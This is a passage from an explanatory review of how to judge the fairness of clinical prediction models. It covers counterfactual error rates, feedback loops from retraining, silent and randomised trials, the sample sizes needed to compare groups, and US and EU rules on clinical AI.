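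The finding that an unconstrained bank never causes decline depends on the bank being more cautious than its borrowers' interests require. A hospital with a tight budget may be too cautious in the same way, but one that earns a fee for each procedure may not be cautious enough. If measurement error leads the bank to underestimate a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, and parity rules are more likely to help. The medical counterpart is a group whose illnesses often go unrecorded.

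As an alternative to parity, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. This requires an estimate of Δ(x). *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) instead uses records of what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions. If the new model is four times as likely as the old one to make the prediction a person received, that person's outcome counts four times. The algorithm returns a new model only if a statistical test indicates that the group's long-term outcomes will reach a chosen level.

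To use this method, a clinic would need a long follow-up period in which its patients and treatments changed little. Its earlier treatment policy would also need to have included some randomness. If the clinic had always treated patients above a 10% risk and never those below, it could not learn from its records how treatment affects patients at 8% risk.

### Judging a model by what would have happened without treatment

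Counterfactual parity criteria deal with prevented cases by comparing predictions with Y⁰, the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) give the example of a school where every student who gets tutoring passes an exam, but only boys attend because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring makes no errors when judged against Y⁰, but it appears to produce false positives among boys when judged against actual exam results, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

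Counterfactual equalized odds requires two rates to be equal across groups:

- Counterfactual sensitivity = P(D = 1 ∣ Y⁰ = 1, A = a)
- Counterfactual false positive rate = P(D = 1 ∣ Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

In the example of prevented cases, these rates are 80% and 10% in both groups, however well the treatment works. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) proposes a way to adjust an existing model's output to meet this criterion. Some researchers use the term "counterfactual fairness" for a different question, how a prediction or decision would change if the person had another race or sex.

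Researchers cannot observe Y⁰ for treated patients, so they estimate it from similar untreated patients, often with the same kind of weighting that corrects for selective testing. Suppose clinicians had treated a random three-quarters of the flagged patients. Of the 80 flagged patients in each group who needed treatment, 20 would have gone untreated and deteriorated. Counting each of them four times recovers the original 80. Adding the 20 unflagged cases gives a total of 100 and a sensitivity of 80%.

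This calculation needs data on who got treatment, what happened to them and why clinicians chose to treat them. It also rests on three assumptions:

- One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This can fail when patients compete for a bed.
- Every patient had some chance of going untreated. This fails when clinicians treat everyone with a flag.
- The data include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. As with selective testing, no check of the data can confirm this.

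Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania to test a model trained to predict what the risk would be without an investigation. An investigation can prevent further harm, so an ordinary model underestimated the risk in families the agency had helped. If the agency had used the ordinary model to choose half of the calls for investigation, it would have left out nearly half of the cases in which it had placed a child outside the home. The model trained to predict risk without an investigation would have included 73% of these placement cases.

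The ordinary model nonetheless scored better on standard checks. On those checks, the counterfactual model also appeared poorly calibrated by race, because the agency was more likely to investigate cases involving Black families. When evaluated against estimates of Y⁰, it was well calibrated for both Black and white families. Coston and colleagues prove that ordinary parity implies counterfactual parity only under conditions that rarely hold, and their experiments show that correcting for ordinary parity can worsen counterfactual parity.

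In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) examined a model that an American health system used to identify patients at high risk of severe COVID-19. Doctors considered its scores when deciding whether to transfer patients to a dedicated COVID-19 hospital. The researchers defined the treatment as this transfer and the outcome as 30-day readmission or death. They compared six groups, defined by age and race, among 3,519 patients.

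The average and largest gaps in error rates both failed the researchers' test, which allowed 10 percentage points more than chance would produce. Most of the difference was between older and younger patients, but error rates also differed somewhat by race within each age group. The study had too few younger Black patients to give a margin of error for their rate of missed cases, and in simulations the method overstated small gaps when samples were small. *FairLogue* (2026) provides a Python version that will make the method easier to use but will not solve the shortage of data.

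Counterfactual error rates correct for cases that treatment prevented, but they have the other weaknesses of error rates. In the example, they are the same in two groups even though treatment prevented 60 cases in one and 20 in the other.

### Retraining on altered data

Hospitals retrain models to keep up with changes in patients and care. If the new data include patients who did well because of the old model, retraining can undo the benefit.

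In each group in the example, the model flagged 170 patients, 80 of whom (47%) would have deteriorated without treatment. With treatment, 20 (12%) deteriorated in group 1 and 60 (35%) in group 2. If the hospital retrains the model on these outcomes, with group membership as an input and a risk threshold of 20%, the new model will flag such patients only in group 2. Similar patients in group 1 will go untreated because treatment had lowered their group's recorded rate below the threshold, and 60 more of every 170 will deteriorate.

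When clinicians withhold treatment because of a pessimistic prediction, retraining the model on the outcomes can make the prediction more pessimistic. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine an intensive care unit that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. After retraining on these deaths, the model estimates their chance at zero. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the unit's data would not reflect the improvement because none of them would receive it.

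Refusing ECMO can still be right. ECMO may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a heart transplant, while another patient with an equally high risk of death might benefit. A model that predicts only death cannot distinguish between these two patients.

Both retraining examples are hypothetical. Balcarcel and colleagues report that evidence and guidance on updating clinical models are scarce, so it is hard to say how often retraining causes this kind of harm or which groups it affects most.

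*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This weakens the feedback loop but leaves less data to learn from. The paper also suggests learning from patients who received treatment despite a poor prognosis, though doctors may have treated them because they seemed unusually likely to recover.

A more direct remedy is to train a model to predict each patient's outcome under a specified treatment. A prevented case then counts as evidence that treatment works, not that the patient was at low risk. Such a model needs data from randomised trials, or records detailed enough to make it plausible that no unmeasured factor affected both treatment and outcome.

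Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If the model appears to overestimate risk mainly when clinicians follow its advice, successful treatment is a likely explanation, and retraining on those outcomes would be a mistake.

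## Measuring whether a deployed model improves health equity

Researchers mostly judge the fairness of clinical models from their predictions, without following what happens to patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) identified 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 were developed for health care. Of the 63, 47 compared predictive performance between groups, 15 compared the model's output, such as the share of patients flagged, without reference to outcomes, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured clinical usefulness.

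These counts are approximate because the review searched only through October 2024 and excluded metrics that need counterfactual predictions, such as counterfactual equalized odds. A few additions would not change the overall picture. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Advancing Health Equity through Multi-Level Fairness in Health Informatics*, found a similar gap in research on reducing bias: many studies do not examine whether fairer predictions led to better care or health.

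### What parity metrics are good for

A team can calculate parity metrics in an afternoon from existing records, before the model affects anyone. These metrics also require fairly little data. If a model's sensitivity is 80% in one group and 70% in another, a team needs about 290 patients with the condition from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 2,900 records per group if a tenth of patients have the condition.

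Parity checks can expose faults such as the chest drain shortcut, and hospitals can repeat them every month. Matos and colleagues warn of "fairness drift", in which the groups that initially benefited least from a model may be the first to suffer as its performance declines.

A warning based on a group's measured performance should include a margin of error. If a group includes only 50 sick patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% could be off by 11 percentage points in either direction. Matos and colleagues report that studies rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics and that sample size requirements remain largely unaddressed. They prefer to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than pursue parity regardless of the consequences.

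They also advise against using equalized odds as a single metric, because it merges two error rates and is hard to interpret. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups and plotting calibration for each one. The team based this advice on expert judgement and did not test the metrics on patient data. AUROC also needs careful interpretation. In the study of opioid use after surgery, it was higher for Black patients partly because they were a more varied group.

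### Choosing the outcome and the comparison

To measure equity directly, a team has to follow everyone in each group who was eligible for the model's help, including patients it did not flag and patients who never came back. Counting only treated patients would leave out the people with the worst access to care. The team also needs to estimate what would have happened without the model.

Even with perfect data, the answer can depend on how the team expresses the gap. Suppose a model prevents deaths in two groups.

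| Deaths per 100 eligible patients | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Difference between groups | 6 | 5 |
| Ratio of group 2 to group 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The model saves more lives in group 2, and the difference in death rates narrows. But patients in group 2 were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients in group 1 before the model was introduced, and are now 3.5 times as likely. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could report either progress or failure. Teams should choose the measure in advance and publish the death rates for both groups, which would also reveal any levelling down.

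Recording the steps between a model's flag and the patient's outcome helps explain a gap in outcomes between groups. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (Dambha-Miller, Smith and Michels, 2026) recommends checking at set times who uses a technology, how accurate it is and whom clinicians refer. Otherwise a health service may not notice that the benefits go mainly to people already comfortable with digital services.

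In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, software reviews requests for treatment before the insurer agrees to pay. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Breaking these figures down by race or income would show whether some patients depended more than others on human review to get approval.

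### Evidence before a model affects care

Decision modelling combines a model's predictions with estimates of how well treatment works and how much harm it does to calculate the expected benefit for each group, as in the subgroup net benefit calculations and the decision tree for UTICalc. This can show that a model is unlikely to help some group, or that the conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption. The analyst has to assume that clinicians will follow the advice and that patients will attend, so decision modelling cannot test either.

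**Equity-weighted cost-effectiveness analysis** adds the cost of the programme. Economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. An ordinary analysis asks whether a programme produces more QALYs than the same money would have produced elsewhere. The equity-weighted version asks this for each group and then adds up the answers:

weighted gain = sum over groups of w × (QALYs gained − QALYs lost elsewhere)

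The weight, w, is larger for groups whose health the analyst wants to prioritize. Suppose a model gives 30 QALYs to the richer half of a population and 20 to the poorer half, but the money would otherwise have paid for care worth 15 QALYs to the richer half and 25 to the poorer half. On net, the richer half gains 15 QALYs and the poorer half loses 5. An analyst who weighted both halves equally would approve the model because the total rises by 10. An analyst who gave the richer half a weight of 1 and the poorer half a weight above 3 would reject it, even though the model itself helps both halves.

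The UK Biobank lung cancer model offers a clinical example, although its researchers did not analyse it this way. When only 3% of people could have a scan, the thresholds that most favoured the most deprived fifth raised that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the benefit to each of the other fifths by about 2.05 on average. Both policies have the same limit on scans, so they should cost a similar amount. Favouring the most deprived fifth is therefore worthwhile if benefits to that group are given more than about 2 times the weight of benefits to the others (4 × 2.05 divided by 4.2). With scans for only 1% of people, the weight would have to be above 2.25. The calculation shows how strongly a health service must value equity to prefer one policy, but the service still has to decide whether it values equity that much.

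In a **silent trial**, the model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its output. The team can check whether the data arrive in time, whether inputs are missing more often in some groups, and how error rates and calibration compare across groups. Nobody acts on the predictions, so cases prevented because of the model do not distort the results. For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether the model helps anyone.

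*The silent trial* (2022), by Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The team's model read ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which infants had an obstruction. Its AUROC had been 0.90 on old data but was 0.50 on new patients, no better than chance. The team traced the problem to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

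Large projects have problems like this too. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2021 outside evaluation of Epic's sepsis model that covered 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite a model for severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC fell to 0.60 on new data from 87,662 deliveries and recovered to 0.75 after local refitting.

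### Evidence from patients

In a **staged rollout**, hospitals start using a model at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. This lets evaluators separate the model's effect from changes that affect every hospital at once, such as a bad flu season. If the order is random, the rollout is a randomised experiment called a stepped-wedge trial.

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, introduced a model in stages across 19 hospitals to warn of deterioration in patients. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020), Escobar, Liu and colleagues compared patients who triggered an alert with patients at hospitals without the system whose scores would have triggered one. Those at hospitals with the system had a 16% lower risk of dying within 30 days, with a plausible range of 10% to 22%.

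That result is for all patients together, but researchers could make the same comparison within each racial or income group. They would need to consider the order in which the hospitals started, which was not random. If a health system gives a model to its best-resourced hospitals first, differences between those hospitals and the rest may look like effects of the model.

A **randomised trial** gives the strongest evidence because chance determines who gets care guided by the model. Researchers can randomise patients, as the trials of phone calls and AI eye screening did, and compare outcomes within each group. Randomising doctors or whole clinics is better if doctors might learn from the model and change how they treat the comparison patients. This requires more patients because people treated in the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

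The phone call and eye screening trials measured attendance and completed exams, so neither could show whether patients' health improved. Even trials of this kind are unusual. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of cleared devices that use AI.

### How many patients a comparison between groups needs

A trial large enough to show that a model works is usually far too small to show whether it works equally well for two groups. Suppose a trial randomises N patients, half of them to the model, and the outcome has a variance of σ² in every group. The variance of the estimated overall effect is 4σ²/N. In a group that makes up a share p of the patients, the variance of the effect is 4σ²/(pN), and in everyone else it is 4σ²/[(1 − p)N]. The variance of the difference between those two effects is their sum:

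variance of the difference = (4σ²/N) × 1 / [p(1 − p)]

The last fraction is how many times larger the trial must be to detect a difference between groups as large as the overall effect. It is 4 for two groups of equal size and about 11 if one group makes up 10% of patients.

For example, a trial needs about 1,800 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 20% to 15%. The table shows how many patients it needs to detect a difference in effect between groups.

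| Smaller group's share of patients | To detect a difference of 5 points | To detect a difference of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7,200 | 28,900 |
| 20% | 11,300 | 45,100 |
| 10% | 20,100 | 80,200 |
| 5% | 38,000 | 152,000 |

The second column may be more realistic. If complications fall by 6 percentage points in one group and 3.5 in another, the 2.5-point difference matters to patients but is only half the average effect.

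In the phone call trial of 5,840 patients, missed appointments fell by an estimated 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. For the difference in benefit between two patient groups of equal size, the margin would have been about 4.9 points, so a trial of that size would usually miss a 3-point difference.

Researchers sometimes try to avoid this problem by testing each group separately. However, a small group may benefit as much as a large one without the effect being statistically significant, because the small group's estimate is less certain. Researchers may then wrongly conclude that only the large group benefited.

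If a trial recruits extra members of the smaller group until both groups are the same size, the multiple falls from 11 to 4, although recruitment may take longer. Pooling data across hospitals also helps. The Kaiser Permanente study included about 44,000 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold, more than most trials could enrol.

Another option is to test whether each group benefits, which is close to what Goodman and colleagues proposed in their 2018 editorial. In the example, this takes about 1,800 patients from each group, or 3,600 in total, half as many as a test for a 5-point difference between groups of equal size. It would not show whether the gap had narrowed, but it would detect a model that helped one group and did nothing for the other.

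### What guidelines and laws ask for

None of the main rules requires a hospital to show that a model improves health outcomes in every group.

The TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, published in 2024, recommends that researchers describe how they addressed fairness and report performance in important subgroups. Matos and colleagues note that such guidelines cover fairness cautiously and in little detail, partly because researchers disagree on how to define a fairness metric. TRIPOD+AI concerns what authors disclose about a model, so a paper can follow it fully while reporting that the model performs badly.

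Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applies it to decision support tools. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections and Advance Health Care* explains that organisations must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI and similar tools in care. In October 2025 a court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force, which includes the section on decision support tools. This rule bears more directly on patients than the others because it covers how a hospital uses a tool, but its duty to look for discrimination does not require the hospital to measure outcomes.

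Until now, US certification rules for electronic record software have required the most detail. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. The government's guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists fairness in the original test data, outside data and local data, as well as references to any evaluation of whether the tool reduced illness, deaths or time in hospital. This last item covered patient outcomes directly but did not require results by group.

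However, developers could mark several items as unavailable, including the outcome evaluations and fairness in outside or local data. They had to report fairness in test data from the same source as the training data. This required evidence was the weakest, because X-ray models that were fair at one hospital were often unfair at others.

ONC, the federal office that oversees certification, is about to end even these requirements. Its deregulatory rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that the rule removes all 31 items, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools. ONC argued that clinicians rarely read the information and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination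 rule.

Most public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which is a good reply to ONC's first argument. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, but smaller ones may have little bargaining power. Britain's National Health Service has a similar problem. Dambha-Miller and colleagues note that its purchasing rules require evidence of safety and effectiveness but not full disclosure of the training data, so buyers depend largely on what manufacturers tell them.

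The EU AI Act classes AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues. Developers will have to pass a conformity assessment, provide information to users and allow for human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Dambha-Miller and colleagues credit the Act with stronger expectations for monitoring after deployment, but they argue that current governance still focuses on the algorithm and gives less attention to who benefits.

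| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting guideline in use since 2024 | Model performance |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | In force | Discrimination in how organisations use tools |
| US certification rules | Disclosure duties end on 28 December | Model performance, with an optional item on patient outcomes |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Safety, transparency and oversight of the system |

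### RISED, a test before deployment

Reporting guidelines do not set a standard that a model has to meet. RISED, the framework by Bellibatlu and colleagues, tries to supply one. It examines five properties:

- Reliability: whether predictions stay the same when a hospital records the same facts in a different format.
- Inclusivity: whether AUROC and calibration are similar across demographic groups.
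- Sensitivity: how many decisions change when the threshold moves. This is a different meaning from the share of sick patients flagged.
- Equity: whether predictions match an independent measure of clinical need.
- Deployability: whether the model is fast enough and explains its predictions consistently.

For most of these, the software calculates a 95% confidence interval and returns a result of pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive result is useful because it prevents a team from mistaking a shortage of data for evidence of fairness.

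Bellibatlu and colleagues applied RISED to seven health datasets. On records from 99,492 hospital patients with diabetes, the model passed the Reliability test easily, but AUROC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, and up to 49.1% of decisions changed when the threshold moved. In data from a 2024 telephone survey, up to 64.2% of decisions changed. The questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol had been dropped that year, so the model lacked two important predictors of heart disease. RISED gave inconclusive verdicts on a smaller survey of 4,096 people.

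A failed test does not always mean patients would be harmed. Many of the changed decisions may affect people near a well-chosen threshold, who have little to gain or lose. A gap in AUROC may only reflect that one group is more varied than another.

Passing RISED does not guarantee that a model will improve health equity either. Equity is a diagnostic result in RISED, not a test a model can fail, and calculating it requires an independent measure of need, which many hospitals lack. A model trained on medical costs could therefore pass the other tests, and the hospital would have to notice the warning in the Equity result and act on it. The researchers tested the framework on existing datasets, one of them synthetic, so no clinician used the predictions to treat anyone. RISED can help a hospital decide whether a model is ready for a silent trial, but the hospital would still need a rollout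 or randomised trial to find out whether patients in each group are better off.
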